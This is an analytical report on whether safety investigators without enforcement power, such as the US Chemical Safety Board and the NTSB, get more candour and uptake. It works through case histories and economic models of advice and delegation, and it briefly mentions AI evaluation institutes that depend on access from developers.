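# Are safety investigators more candid when they have no enforcement power?

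## What these bodies can and cannot do

Governments often separate finding out why something went wrong from punishing whoever was responsible. A regulator writes and enforces rules, while a separate body investigates, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but cannot make rules or impose penalties. Such bodies investigate plane crashes, chemical fires, misspent public money and unfair treatment by government offices, and a few governments now have institutes with similarly limited powers that test AI models. People may speak more freely to an investigator who cannot punish them, but they may also find that investigator easier to ignore.

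A case from Ohio shows the division of labour. Shortly after midnight on 8 April 2021, flammable vapour escaped from a kettle at the Yenkin-Majestic Paint Corporation's resin plant in Columbus, spread through the building and exploded. One worker died and eight went to hospital. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, found that the company had altered the kettle improperly and put it back into service even though its new cover had already failed once. In October 2021, OSHA cited the company for 35 violations and proposed $709,960 in penalties (US Department of Labor, 2021). The company contested the citations later that month, according to the inspection data in *Yenkin-Majestic Paint Corporation*.

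The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the same explosion and traced it to the same cover. The board could not fine anybody. In November 2023 it issued five recommendations to the company, including gas detectors with alarms, flame-resistant uniforms, and procedures that extend to low-pressure vessels. The company did not reply, and in September 2025 the board voted to mark all five "Open – Unacceptable Response/No Response Received" (Messer, 2025, *Board Action Report*). The board wrote again in February and September 2026. According to the dates in *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026), the September letter went out nine days after the company pleaded guilty to a federal crime over the explosion. Prosecutors had charged the company with negligent endangerment (Salley, 2026, *Safety board*).

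### The bodies

Accident boards investigate crashes, explosions and similar events to prevent more of them, and leave guilt and liability to the courts. The model came from aviation. *Independence in Investigation of Transport Accidents* (2019), from the Brussels non-profit European Transport Safety Council, recounts that manufacturers, airlines and pilots wanted to know exactly what had happened in each crash, and that many of them thought a criminal investigation was the wrong way to find out. The 1944 Chicago Convention therefore obliged states to investigate aviation accidents. The US Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1966 as part of the Department of Transportation, then made it a separate agency in 1974, reasoning that it would have to criticise the agencies that regulate transport. Congress later modelled the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) on the NTSB,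 according to the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*. J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, puts the CSB at five presidential appointees and about 40 staff.

An inspector general is an auditor and investigator who looks for waste, fraud and abuse from inside a government agency. Congress created the modern system in 1978 and enlarged it in 1988. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Inspectors General* reports that more than 70 federal agencies have an inspector general's office.

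An ombudsman investigates complaints that a public office has treated someone unfairly or incompetently, then recommends a remedy. The UK's Parliamentary Ombudsman does this for government departments and reports to Parliament, but a department can refuse the remedy.

Advisory science bodies assess hazards for other bodies, which decide what to do about them. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses how risky a food additive or pesticide is, while the European Commission and the member states decide whether to allow it. In the United States, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) studies dangers at work and recommends exposure limits, while OSHA sets the binding limits.

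AI evaluation institutes are public bodies that test AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have relied largely on access that developers agree to give them. The European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate models, but it is better classed as a regulator because the Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and can fine the companies that make them.

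### Five powers

Most of the fact-finding bodies above have some of the five powers that critics lump together when they say such bodies have "no teeth."

Both American accident boards have strong powers to compel evidence, meaning they can demand documents, access or testimony. The Chemical Safety Board's founding statute, reproduced in its *Legislative Authority*, lets investigators subpoena witnesses and papers, order companies that handle extremely hazardous substances to answer questions in writing, and enter a site after a serious release to inspect records and take samples. A federal appeals court has affirmed that the subpoenas can cover information about potential future releases, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *CSB's Subpoena Power Extends to Potential Chemical Releases*. The NTSB has similar authority, but under the U.S. Code it must ask a federal district court to enforce a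 subpoena that someone has disobeyed, and the judge may then treat further refusal as contempt. The sanction for withholding evidence applies regardless of what the person did or failed to do before the accident.

The NTSB can also press companies to share information without a subpoena or fine. It invites companies whose staff or products were involved in an accident to join the investigation as "parties" and supply technical experts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), it can expel a party that withholds information.

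No one in the executive branch can stop the CSB from publishing a report. Congress barred every federal official from requiring the board to submit its reports for approval before they go to Congress, and it exempted the reports from review by any agency or court. Inspectors general, by contrast, work under the general supervision of the heads of the agencies they investigate. *Chapter 4* of the U.S. Code limits that supervision: an agency head may not prevent an inspector general from starting or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena during one.

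The power to demand a reply depends on a duty to respond, meaning a legal obligation to answer a recommendation publicly, with reasons, by a deadline. When the NTSB sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the U.S. Code gives the Secretary 90 days to state in writing whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The Secretary must explain any refusal, and the board posts the recommendation and the response online. For CSB recommendations, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Secretary of Labor have 180 days to respond. Neither deadline applies to private companies, so Yenkin-Majestic missed no deadline when it left three letters unanswered. ETSC proposes going further than Congress did by requiring every recipient to respond, monitoring what recipients then do and publishing the results. Even under a strict duty of this kind,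 a minister can comply by sending a reasoned refusal on time.

Rulemaking power is the authority to set binding requirements. The CSB can require companies to report accidental releases, and the EPA enforces that requirement. The board can only propose other rules to the EPA or the Department of Labor, which may decline them. The NTSB may issue regulations only to carry out its own work.

Here, "the power to punish" means enforcement power in general, which covers fines, orders to stop, and granting or withdrawing permission. The CSB issues no fines or citations. The NTSB's regulations describe its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties" and rule out using them to determine anyone's liability or blame. Inspectors general cannot punish either, but the U.S. Code requires them to report to the Attorney General when they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone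 has broken federal criminal law, so a nervous employee might see little difference between talking to them and talking to an enforcement agency.

The table compares these three kinds of American fact-finding body with a regulator, the EPA.

| Body | Compel evidence | Publish | Demand a reply | Make rules | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Safety Board | Yes: subpoenas, written answers, entry to sites | Yes, without prior approval | From the EPA and the Secretary of Labor, in 180 days; not from companies | One: the reporting of accidental releases | No |
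| National Transportation Safety Board | Yes: subpoenas (through the courts), written answers, entry to sites | Yes | From the Secretary of Transportation, in 90 days; not from companies | Only for its own work | Not for causing an accident; its investigation procedures do include a section on civil penalties |
| Inspector general of a federal agency | Yes: agency records, and subpoenas for documents | Yes | Weak: the agency head sends the inspector general's periodic reports on to Congress, with comments | No | No, but must report suspected crimes to the Attorney General |
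| Environmental Protection Agency (regulator) | Yes, including subpoenas | Yes | Can require companies to answer its requests for information | Yes | Yes |

The CSB has about as much power to gather evidence as the EPA. Congress even let the board use the EPA's own information-gathering authority, including subpoenas. The board's powers fall short only in the last three columns, and are missing entirely only in the last. The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute without a statute, so the institute began with no legal right to see a model. The two bodies lack different powers, though people call both toothless. The power to fine companies would not by itself give the institute the access that the CSB already has, and a right of access would not make companies answer the CSB's letters.

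### Candour and uptake

Investigators and the people who talk to them differ in candour often enough that the two kinds need separate names. Witness candour is how fully and truthfully people tell an investigator what they know. Report candour is how fully and plainly the investigator publishes what it found, including the faults of government and of powerful firms.

Witness candour matters because some facts about an accident leave little trace on paper. In August 2025 an explosion killed two workers at U.S. Steel's Clairton Coke Works near Pittsburgh. OSHA fined the company $118,214, and the CSB followed with a report a year later. According to *Federal safety agency issues final report into 2025 blast* (Raby, 2026), the CSB found that employees had been cleaning valve seats with pressurised water for at least three years without a written procedure. An investigator won't find a habit like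 that in the company's manuals, so someone who has done the work or watched it has to mention it.

Uptake is whether recipients act on a finding or recommendation. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) tracks this for its own recommendations. According to its *Recent Recommendation Status Updates*, staff evaluate each response and board members vote on a status. The chair, Steve Owens, has said that most companies implement what the board recommends, which would make Yenkin-Majestic an exception.

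An invented case shows how witness candour, report candour and uptake can differ. Suppose that a fire breaks out in a ferry's engine room, and the country's accident board promises the crew that nothing they tell it will reach the police or their employer. The engineers tell the board everything, including that they had been switching off a faulty heat alarm for two years, and that their manager and the government inspector who passed the ship each spring both knew. The board depends on the inspector's ministry for next year's budget. Its report recommends a new alarm but leaves out the inspector, and the ferry company fits the alarm within a month. Witness candour was high and report candour was low, while uptake was complete, partly because the board had asked for so little.

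In a second case, two details differ. The crew get no such promise and, on their lawyers' advice, say nothing, and the board has a budget that the ministry cannot touch. Its investigators work out from the ship's data recorder that the alarm was off, find the inspector's signature on the last certificate, and publish a report that names the ministry. The ministry files the report and changes nothing. Witness candour is low, report candour is high and uptake is zero. Ranking the two boards by the share of their recommendations that were adopted would put the timid one first.

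The board could not fine anybody in either version. The two versions differed in the protection of testimony and in security of office, meaning how well an investigator's post, budget and mandate are shielded from those it may criticise. The question for the rest of this report is therefore whether, with other things equal, removing rulemaking and enforcement power raises either kind of candour, and how it affects uptake. Those other things include at least the power to compel evidence, the protection of testimony, security of office and the duty to respond. The clean test would take two bodies alike in all of these, give only one of them the authority to make rules and punish, and compare what witnesses told each, what each published and what happened afterwards.

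It is hard to isolate the effect of having no enforcement power, because legislators can give a body other protections at the same time. Congress gave the CSB no power to fine, and in the same statute it gave the members five-year terms, allowed the President to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and exempted their reports from review. If those reports turn out to be blunter than a regulator's, any of these provisions could be the reason. The rules on testimony complicate the comparison further. Congress barred litigants from using the board's conclusions in suits for damages, but made the records and information the board obtains available to the EPA, the Secretary of Labor, Congress and the public, with an exception for commercially sensitive material. ETSC's principles, by contrast, would keep witnesses' evidence strictly confidential to the investigation.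 Under the CSB's statute as written, if a worker admits to an investigator that he skipped an inspection, the investigator cannot punish anyone, but OSHA, which can fine his employer, may be able to read what he said.

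## The case that separation makes investigators candid

Supporters of separate investigators would say it is a mistake to let OSHA read a worker's admission, because a worker who knows this may happen has a good reason not to make one. Pieter van Vollenhoven, a former chairman of the Dutch Safety Board, argued in his lecture *Independent accident investigation* that witnesses need legal guarantees before they are free to tell the truth, and that no court should use an investigator's final report as evidence. ETSC drew most of its briefing from his writings and experience. The full case has four premises. People hide what could get them punished. An investigator that wrote the rules has to judge its own work. A prosecutor looks for a breach and may miss the wider causes. A body that does not have to carry out a remedy can recommend the one it believes in.

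Much of this reasoning comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standards for investigating air accidents in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Its council adopted the first version in 1951 but did not add an objective until 1975, according to the list of amendments in the text reprinted by France's air accident bureau, BEA (2024). Under the current text, the sole objective is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. ICAO added a provision on separating investigations from judicial proceedings in 1994 and strengthened it in 2010. It did not require each state to have an investigation authority independent of its aviation authorities until 2016. ICAO first put that requirement to governments in its *Proposal for the amendment of Annex 13* (2013), when its audits showed that 54.4 per cent of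 states had no law providing for an independent investigator.

The standard on objectives limits the purpose of an investigation, and the standard on independence limits who may interfere with it. Neither lists powers that investigators may not have.

### People withhold what could be used to punish them

On 5 October 1999 two commuter trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London, killing 31 people and injuring more than 400. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. At the time, police and government rail inspectors sealed off crash sites while they investigated whether anyone had committed a crime. Witnesses told Cullen that this practice encouraged people to "clam up" and seek legal advice, The Independent reported.

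Cullen's report led to two changes, which the transport lawyers Jackson and Kyle (2018) describe in *A Highways Accident Investigation Branch*. Britain created the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, which is separate from the rest of the industry, opened in 2005 and cannot prosecute. It also protected the evidence that the branch collects. Nobody can use a witness's statement to the branch in criminal or civil proceedings without a court's permission. Coroners cannot order disclosure, and a court can give the police access only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the harm to the investigation, to future investigations and to public safety.

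The High Court explained the reasoning in 2016, when it refused to give the Chief Constable of Sussex the statements that witnesses had made to Britain's air accident investigators. The investigation concerned an aircraft that crashed onto a main road during an air show at Shoreham, killing 11 people. The court held that disclosure would have a "serious and chilling effect" on people's willingness to answer with the candour that such investigations need.

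The weakness in this premise is that a witness's risk depends on everyone who can obtain the statement, not only the investigator. Jackson and Kyle give an example, though they do not offer it as an objection. They considered a roads investigator that the government might set up in "shadow" form, without new legislation. It could not punish anyone, but the police could obtain its evidence and use it to win convictions, and other people could use it to bring civil claims. The two lawyers therefore expected the body to have great difficulty getting cooperation. The rail branch has no enforcement power either, but the testimony witnesses give it is protected. An investigator's lack of power also does not stop an employer from dismissing a worker who talks.

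A weaker form of the premise remains plausible. Few witnesses know the disclosure rules, and a frightened one may find it easier to trust an official who plainly cannot fine or arrest anybody than one who can but promises not to. Measuring how much easier would require comparing what people tell investigators who can punish with what they tell investigators who cannot. Cullen's witnesses spoke from experience and the Shoreham judge made a prediction, but neither made that comparison.

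### An investigator that wrote the rules must judge itself

Congress considered this problem when it created the US Department of Transportation. The Senate Government Operations Committee (1966) listed the separation of major air accident investigations from the operating agency among the main issues from its hearings. The new department would contain the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose rules or air traffic controllers might have helped to cause a crash. Congress made the NTSB independent in its judgments but placed it inside the department, which handled its budget, personnel and other administration.

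The Senate Commerce Committee's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974) describes how officials pressured the board over its reports. In October 1970 the head of the FAA and his deputy asked the board to let the FAA revise accident reports before publication. One unreleased report held the FAA partly responsible for a 1969 mid-air collision that killed more than 80 people. The board refused. In 1973 an assistant secretary of transportation warned the board's chairman that the administration could discipline its Republican members over the contents of the annual report.

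In their letters to the committee, the members gave conflicting accounts of what happened next. One recalled a message that the board should avoid public criticism of the FAA. Another said that the chairman never used the word "discipline" with her. The chairman wrote that the assistant secretary later told him to ignore the threat, and that the argument concerned a passage on the board's place within the department. The accident reports may have been unaffected, since two members wrote that they knew of no attempt by the department to influence one.

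The committee was unimpressed. It wrote that Congress had meant the board to be "free (and feel free)" to criticise the FAA, and that the appearance of independence was as important as the reality. Congress then took the board out of the department. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes its reasoning that an agency could do this work properly only if it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency.

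Cullen faced a similar question in Britain, where Her Majesty's Railway Inspectorate both investigated accidents and oversaw the industry's standards. Its lawyers told him that there was no evidence of a conflict of interest and that each job informed the other. The second point has some merit, because inspectors who investigate crashes learn where their own rules fail. Cullen still accepted that a safety regulator should not investigate when it might have to examine its own decisions. Turner (2024), writing for Britain's rail regulator, describes how the work was then split between one body for standards, another for investigating accidents, and the old inspectorate, now part of the regulator, for regulation.

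This evidence supports separating the investigator from the regulator, but it does not show that the investigator must have little power. The NTSB could not regulate airlines in 1970, yet the FAA still pressured it. The Senate committee blamed the fact that the two agencies shared a department and a headquarters building. It proposed making the board independent of all other agencies and giving it more influence. Its bill let the board argue for safety in other agencies' rulemaking and gave the Secretary of Transportation 60 days to answer the board's recommendations in writing, a deadline that is now 90 days. The board even had a small part in enforcement, deciding pilots' appeals over their certificates.

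ICAO asked for less separation than Congress did. Its 2013 proposal defined an independent investigator as one "functionally separate" from the aviation authorities, and allowed a ministry to keep supervising the investigator's finances, administration and working methods.

Separation from the regulator also leaves other conflicts of interest in place. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* reports that critics want the board to use government laboratories and universities instead of experts from the companies that are parties to its investigations, because those companies have a stake in the outcome. According to Jackson and Kyle, an adviser to the EU's highest court concluded that the Polish rail investigator was not independent of the transport minister, who also controlled the railway's infrastructure manager and a train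 operator.

In one respect, the premise does apply to enforcement power itself. A body that can ground aircraft will sometimes choose not to. If a model crashes after the investigator allowed it to keep flying, the investigator must examine its own decision, even if no other regulator is involved. This is a good argument against giving investigators continuing authority over rules, licences and orders to stop, a much weaker one against letting them impose fines after the event, and no argument against letting them compel evidence or demand a reply.

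### Prosecutors look for a breach they can prove

A prosecutor has to show that a particular person or company broke a particular law. Showing that a lawful practice made the accident likely, or that a rule was badly written, does not help the case. If a regulator approved the practice, that may help the defence.

Annex 13 sets a different test. A contributing factor is any action, omission, event or condition whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, and identifying one does not imply fault or liability. Suppose a tired pilot misreads an instrument at the end of a shift that was legal but too long. A prosecutor could use the pilot's error as evidence, but an investigator applying Annex 13 could also cite the length of the shift, the manager's decision to schedule it and the regulator's decision to allow it, because changing any of the three would have reduced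 the risk.

*Transport accident and incident investigation in the European Union* takes the same approach. It says an investigation should establish what happened, how and why, and then what could prevent a repeat and what could limit the harm. None of these questions is about legal responsibility, and the report urges the EU to make investigators totally independent of both regulators and the judiciary. Jackson and Kyle likewise list a sharper focus on root causes among the benefits of the British rail reforms, and they point to a marked improvement in accident statistics afterwards. Those statistics are weak evidence that the investigator contributed because, as Turner notes, the industry also rewrote its safety standards after the Ladbroke Grove inquiry and introduced mandatory safety measures on tracks and trains.

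The premise is about the purpose of an inquiry, and one agency can run inquiries with different purposes. It could have one team explain accidents and another prosecute, provided that the first could not pass testimony to the second. Prosecutors also do not always look as narrowly as the premise implies. To convict a company, they may need to prove that its managers failed, which gives them a reason to look beyond the worker who made the last mistake. They have much less reason to examine the regulator, so the premise is strongest for the regulator's failures.

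A body without enforcement power can also limit what it looks for. Congress told the NTSB to determine the "probable cause" of accidents, and the Senate Commerce Committee noted that experts had been debating what the phrase meant for some time. An investigator who took it to mean the last error before the crash would stop looking at roughly the same point as a prosecutor. After the Ohio paint-plant explosion, OSHA, which was building a case for penalties, and the Chemical Safety Board, which was not, both identified the same faulty kettle cover.

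### A body that does not carry out the remedy can name the one it believes in

A regulator that proposes a rule has to defend it and find the staff to enforce it. The 1966 Senate hearings dealt with applying the Administrative Procedure Act to the new department's safety regulations, and that act generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments. At Cullen's inquiry, critics of the old system argued that a single body with several of these jobs faces internal conflicts over priorities and costs. An investigator has none of these burdens, so it can recommend replacing a whole fleet of old carriages even when the regulator believes the industry would never accept more than extra inspections.

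The Senate Commerce Committee wanted the board to give the public a professional agency with "no responsibility other than safety", and to speak up when other agencies wrote their rules. Often the only people who took part in those proceedings had money at stake. The board would have no regulatory power there and would present its views like any other participant.

This premise concerns rulemaking power and has little to do with punishment. A body that could fine companies but not write rules would be just as free to name its preferred remedy. Even a regulator can publish a recommendation it is not ready to impose, although companies may then treat it as a warning of a coming rule. Advice can also be worse when investigators never have to find out what a remedy costs, because they may sincerely recommend one that nobody could afford and so give the recipient an easy reason to refuse.

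Boards also care whether their recommendations are adopted. In his lecture, Van Vollenhoven said one merit of permanent boards is that they can ensure others carry out their recommendations, and the Chemical Safety Board tracks what happens to its own. A board that wants its recommendations adopted has some of the same reasons as a regulator to ask for less.

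## The case that separation gets findings ignored

Yenkin-Majestic contested OSHA's penalties within weeks but did not answer the Chemical Safety Board's letters. A company still owes the penalty if it ignores an OSHA citation, but it can ignore a Board recommendation without owing anything.

People who want investigators to have more power use contrasts like these to make their case. They say that findings are easy to ignore when they bind nobody, and that being ignored makes the investigations themselves worse. In their view, staff who expect no one to listen investigate less thoroughly, and the best of them work elsewhere. The body also comes to depend on the companies it examines, and it overstates its case because it never has to live with the consequences of its advice.

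The Ohio contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because contesting a citation does not make a plant safer and, by the board chair's account, most companies do act on the board's recommendations. The claims about effort and overstatement have more theory behind them. Economists developed that theory for managers and subordinates, or clients and their advisers, and it helps identify the conditions under which the claims would hold for an accident board.

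### Control without the right to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A superior who has formal authority but knows little about the matter will usually approve whatever a well-informed subordinate proposes, provided their aims are not too far apart. Overloaded superiors do this more often.

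So a non-binding recommendation can still determine what the recipient does. A small transport ministry that receives a long report on a broken rail, from the only people who have examined it, will probably do most of what they suggest. Yenkin-Majestic's managers, by contrast, knew their own plant and would have had to pay for the gas detectors. Non-binding findings are easiest to ignore when the recipient knows the subject or stands to lose from the remedy, and both are often true of companies.

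### Digging less when someone else decides

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate both look for a project worth doing. Each can put in effort for a chance of learning the payoffs of all the candidate projects. They prefer different projects, though each gains something from the other's favourite. If only the subordinate learns the payoffs, the superior approves his proposal. If she learns them too, she picks her own favourite and his work is wasted.

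Suppose a principal has a 50 per cent chance of learning the projects' payoffs, and her favourite project would give her agent 40 per cent of the benefit he would get from his own favourite. If she has the right to decide, his research matters only when she has learned nothing, so success is worth half of his full benefit. If he has the right to decide, success always brings him the full benefit, but he could have expected 20 per cent without it, because half the time she would have found her favourite and suggested it to him. Success is then worth 80 per cent, so he works harder. She also works less because she can no longer overrule him, which makes success worth even more to him. But the projects that go ahead suit him better than her, which Aghion and Tirole call "loss of control".

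By this reasoning, an accident board that expects a ministry's engineers to overrule it has less reason to spend another six months studying a fractured bolt. The model fits a recipient who studies the matter before overruling the board. The case is simpler when the recipient never opens the report, because the board's extra work then achieves nothing.

The right to decide also affects what a subordinate tells his superior. Suppose he has an early hint that would make her own research easier. If her decision would give him 40 per cent of his full benefit, and he has a 60 per cent chance of finding his own favourite while she stays ignorant, he does better to keep quiet. A subordinate she cannot overrule always gains when she knows more. Aghion and Tirole conclude that when the two sides' interests are far apart, "there is more communication by an independent agent", meaning one who holds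 the right to decide. This contradicts the view that weak investigators are the candid ones, though it concerns only what an investigator passes on, not what witnesses tell him. When interests are close and passing on information takes effort, the result can reverse.

In the model, urgency restores the subordinate's effort, as formal power does, because the superior has no time to check his work. Her reputation for leaving minor matters alone also restores it. Aghion and Tirole consider a third case, which is the most useful for accident boards. The superior finds it hard to reverse the subordinate's decision, so she does it only when the stakes are large. The subordinate then makes more effort than he would with no authority, but less than he would with full authority. A duty to respond has a similar but milder effect, since a minister who must publish reasons for a refusal finds it harder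 to refuse.

The claim about weaker staff has less support. Aghion and Tirole point out that people value the right to decide, so an employer who offers it can pay less. A body with no authority to offer must therefore offer something else. But the potential recruits in their model all have the same ability, so the model doesn't show that such a body would attract weaker staff. The recruits also value the chance to show their ability, which a published report on a famous crash gives an investigator.

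*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) gives the best reply to the claim about effort. In its model, the adviser and the decision-maker want the same outcome but start with different beliefs about the facts. Investigating takes the adviser effort, and he can hide evidence but not falsify it. He has two reasons to investigate. He thinks the decision-maker is wrong, so he expects evidence to move her towards his view. She also knows he would hide evidence against his view, so if he reports nothing, she suspects he is hiding something and moves further from his view, which he works to avoid. Both reasons disappear if she lets him make the decision, which is why Che and Kartik write that delegation "can be demotivating". If she keeps the decision, he will sometimes hide what he finds. Che and Kartik still conclude that she does best with an adviser who disagrees with her at least a little.

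An investigator who believes that a ministry underrates some danger might therefore look harder for evidence because they cannot give orders. But one who simply wants stricter rules, whatever the facts, does not expect evidence to persuade the ministry, and Che and Kartik find that such an adviser has less reason to look for it. Neither paper tested its predictions on an accident board, so the theory leaves open whether enforcement power makes investigators work more or less hard.

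### Depending on the goodwill of those under examination

Unlike a regulator that can withhold a licence, an evaluator that needs a company's permission to return next year has a reason to soften this year's report. The UK AI Security Institute is largely in this position.

*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) describes a comparable conflict in financial advisers, who want satisfied customers but may also earn commissions from the firms whose products they recommend. Access can have the same effect as a commission, even without any payment.

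For most purposes, though, the power to compel evidence is enough, and the Chemical Safety Board has that power without being able to fine anyone. A subpoena produces documents and testimony, but it does not make a company's best engineer volunteer an explanation of them. Enforcement power would let the board offer leniency to a company that helps, but it would also give the company a reason to have that engineer say as little as possible.

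### Advice from someone who wants more than the listener does

Supporters of separation like the fact that an investigator can recommend a new fleet of carriages without having to find the money. A minister who knows this will be sceptical of the recommendation. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information an adviser will convey when both sides reason this way. Their adviser knows the facts, the decision-maker does not, and he can tell her anything without penalty. They showed that he will reveal only a range in which the truth lies. Economists call this kind of communication "cheap talk".

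In the standard numerical example, which is covered in a recorded MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a risk is equally likely to be any size between 0 and 1. A minister wants the strictness of her response to match the size of the risk, and her loss is the square of the gap between them. Her adviser knows the size of the risk but always wants a response 0.1 stricter than she does, and she knows about this bias.

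Exact advice cannot work. If she believed every figure he gave, he would add 0.1 to each, and once she started subtracting 0.1 he would add more. Suppose instead that he says only "low" or "high", and both know the cutoff, c, between the two. She then picks the middle of the range he names, which is c/2 for "low" and (1 + c)/2 for "high".

The line holds only if an adviser who sees a risk of exactly c has no preference between the two words. He wants a response of c + 0.1, so that figure must lie halfway between her two responses, at c/2 + 1/4. Solving c + 0.1 = c/2 + 1/4 gives c = 0.3. Her responses are then 0.15 and 0.65, and their midpoint is the 0.4 he wants. The lower range is narrower because the adviser's "low" goes against his own interest, so it is more credible.

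Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, shows that the minister's expected loss equals the variance that remains after the advice, which is w²/12 for a range of width w. The risk falls in the lower range 30 per cent of the time and in the upper range 70 per cent of the time, so her expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. If she let the biased adviser decide, he would always overshoot by 0.1, and her loss would be 0.1², or 0.01. That is about a third of her loss when she takes his advice and decides herself. The same calculation works for other levels of bias.

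| Adviser's bias | What the advice can convey | Minister's loss if she decides on the advice | Minister's loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | One of three ranges, split at about 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | Below or above 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | Below or above 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.0625 |
| 0.3 | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.09 |

When the bias is 0.25 or more, the advice carries no information, so the minister ignores it and picks 0.5 every time. She would do better to let the adviser decide unless the bias is above about 0.29, in which case she should keep the decision and pick 0.5.

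Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reached this conclusion for a wider set of cases. He found that a decision-maker should hand over the decision unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Sometimes her best option is to give the decision to an intermediary. In government, that could be a regulator whose views lie between the minister's and the investigator's. Separation already produces something close to this arrangement.

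In the example, exaggeration does not fool the minister, because she knows about the adviser's bias and allows for it. But she does lose detail, since an adviser who knows that the risk is 0.35 can convey only that it is above 0.3. This leaves the adviser worse off too, because he would also prefer her to be better informed, and it gives him less reason to learn the details. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) models an adviser who must pay for his information. In that model, an adviser who would not pass on details studies the problem less closely.

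Giving the adviser the decision does not make him any less biased. He can now choose the stricter response he wants, and in exchange for his knowledge the minister accepts responses that are consistently a little stricter than the minister would choose. An investigator would face the consequences of its own remedies only if its new powers also meant defending a budget or dealing with angry companies.

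The models also support a narrower kind of power than their conclusions suggest. Handing over the decision means letting the investigator make rules or grant and withdraw permission, and none of the models includes fines. Even these powers may change nothing when a decision has only two options, such as whether to ground an aircraft. In *Accept or Reject*, a model of yes-or-no choices, an uninformed decision-maker follows the adviser's recommendation, so the outcome is the same as if the adviser had decided.

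The losses in the table, 0.031 and 0.01, are the minister's, and the minister presumably cares about the public. If the recipient is a company, its interests may be so far from the investigator's that it learns nothing from the advice and would lose by giving up the decision. The reason to overrule the company anyway is the harm to its workers and neighbours, which isn't counted in the company's own loss. This is the usual argument for regulation, and it holds whether or not the regulator also investigates accidents.

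### Publication, reputation and checkable evidence

Crawford and Sobel's adviser speaks to one person, once, and she cannot check what he says. An accident board differs on each point.

The investigator publishes its report, so insurers, unions, customers and legislators read it along with the company. Some of them can act on it themselves, and others can embarrass a company that refuses to act. Che and Kartik allow for this, noting that the decision-maker in their model could be the general public. Publication therefore weakens the claim that a non-binding finding is easy to ignore, although Yenkin-Majestic still did not reply. It does less to curb exaggeration, because readers who know of a bias will discount for it, just as the minister does.

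A board also makes recommendations for decades, so it has a reputation to protect. Ottaviani's adviser gains repeat business and good publicity from sound advice, and these gains counteract his bias. If concern for its reputation cut a board's bias from 0.1 to 0.05, the minister's loss from relying on its advice would fall by about half, to 0.016. In the model, she would still do better to hand over the decision, but the gain might no longer justify the trouble of moving legal powers. Reputation has this effect only where people eventually learn whether the advice was good. If a railway replaces its carriages and no crash follows, nobody can be sure that the old ones would have failed.

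Wolitzky describes two further ways advice becomes more informative. An adviser may be able to commit in advance to what he will disclose, as a board does when it publishes every investigation under fixed rules. Or the decision-maker may compare advice from two advisers. If she can respond to a disagreement with a decision that both would hate, each has a reason to tell the truth. OSHA and the Chemical Safety Board agreed about the Ohio kettle cover, which gives a sceptical reader more reason to trust each of them.

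Checkable evidence makes the biggest difference. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with models in which an adviser can withhold information but cannot lie. Much of what an accident board reports is closer to the second kind. Anyone with the right training can examine a failed cover or replay a flight recorder, so a minister can have the evidence checked and does not need to trust the board's motives. The limit of "below or above 0.3" therefore largely does not apply to findings about what caused an accident.

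Findings can still be ignored when they depend on judgements that nobody can yet check, such as how likely the same fault is in other plants or whether a remedy is worth its price. Most recommendations depend on judgements like these. Findings based on confidential testimony can also be ignored. If the law stops a board from showing anyone what engineers told it, the minister has to take the board's word for it, so the protection that encourages witnesses to speak can make their evidence easier for her to discount.

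## The case that other protections matter more, and what divides the three views

A legislature can protect testimony, secure an investigator's budget and require ministers to respond, whether or not it also lets the investigator issue fines. People who hold a third view, the protections view, conclude that the other two sides are arguing about the wrong power. They think witnesses speak openly when the law keeps their words from police, regulators and employers. They also think investigators write plainly when nobody can sack them, withdraw their access or hold back their reports, and that recipients act on findings when they have to answer in public and another body can compel action.

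New Zealand's accident commission, TAIC, can summon a reluctant witness, but a 1990 Act forbids it to disclose the witness's statements outside the investigation unless the High Court orders it to. On the protections view, an engineer deciding how much to admit should care about this protection, and would have little more to fear if the commission could also fine airlines.

### Auditors, accident investigators and ombudsmen

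The clearest list of such protections comes from supreme audit institutions, the national bodies that check how governments spend public money. Their Mexico Declaration of 2007 contains eight principles of independence, which OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) sets out. An audit institution needs a legal framework that works in practice, secure tenure and legal immunity for its head, a broad mandate, unrestricted access to information, a right and duty to report, freedom to decide what to publish and when, effective follow-up of its recommendations, and control of adequate resources. None of the principles concerns penalties, although some audit institutions are courts that can hold officials liable. They also omit protected testimony, probably because auditors work mainly from records.

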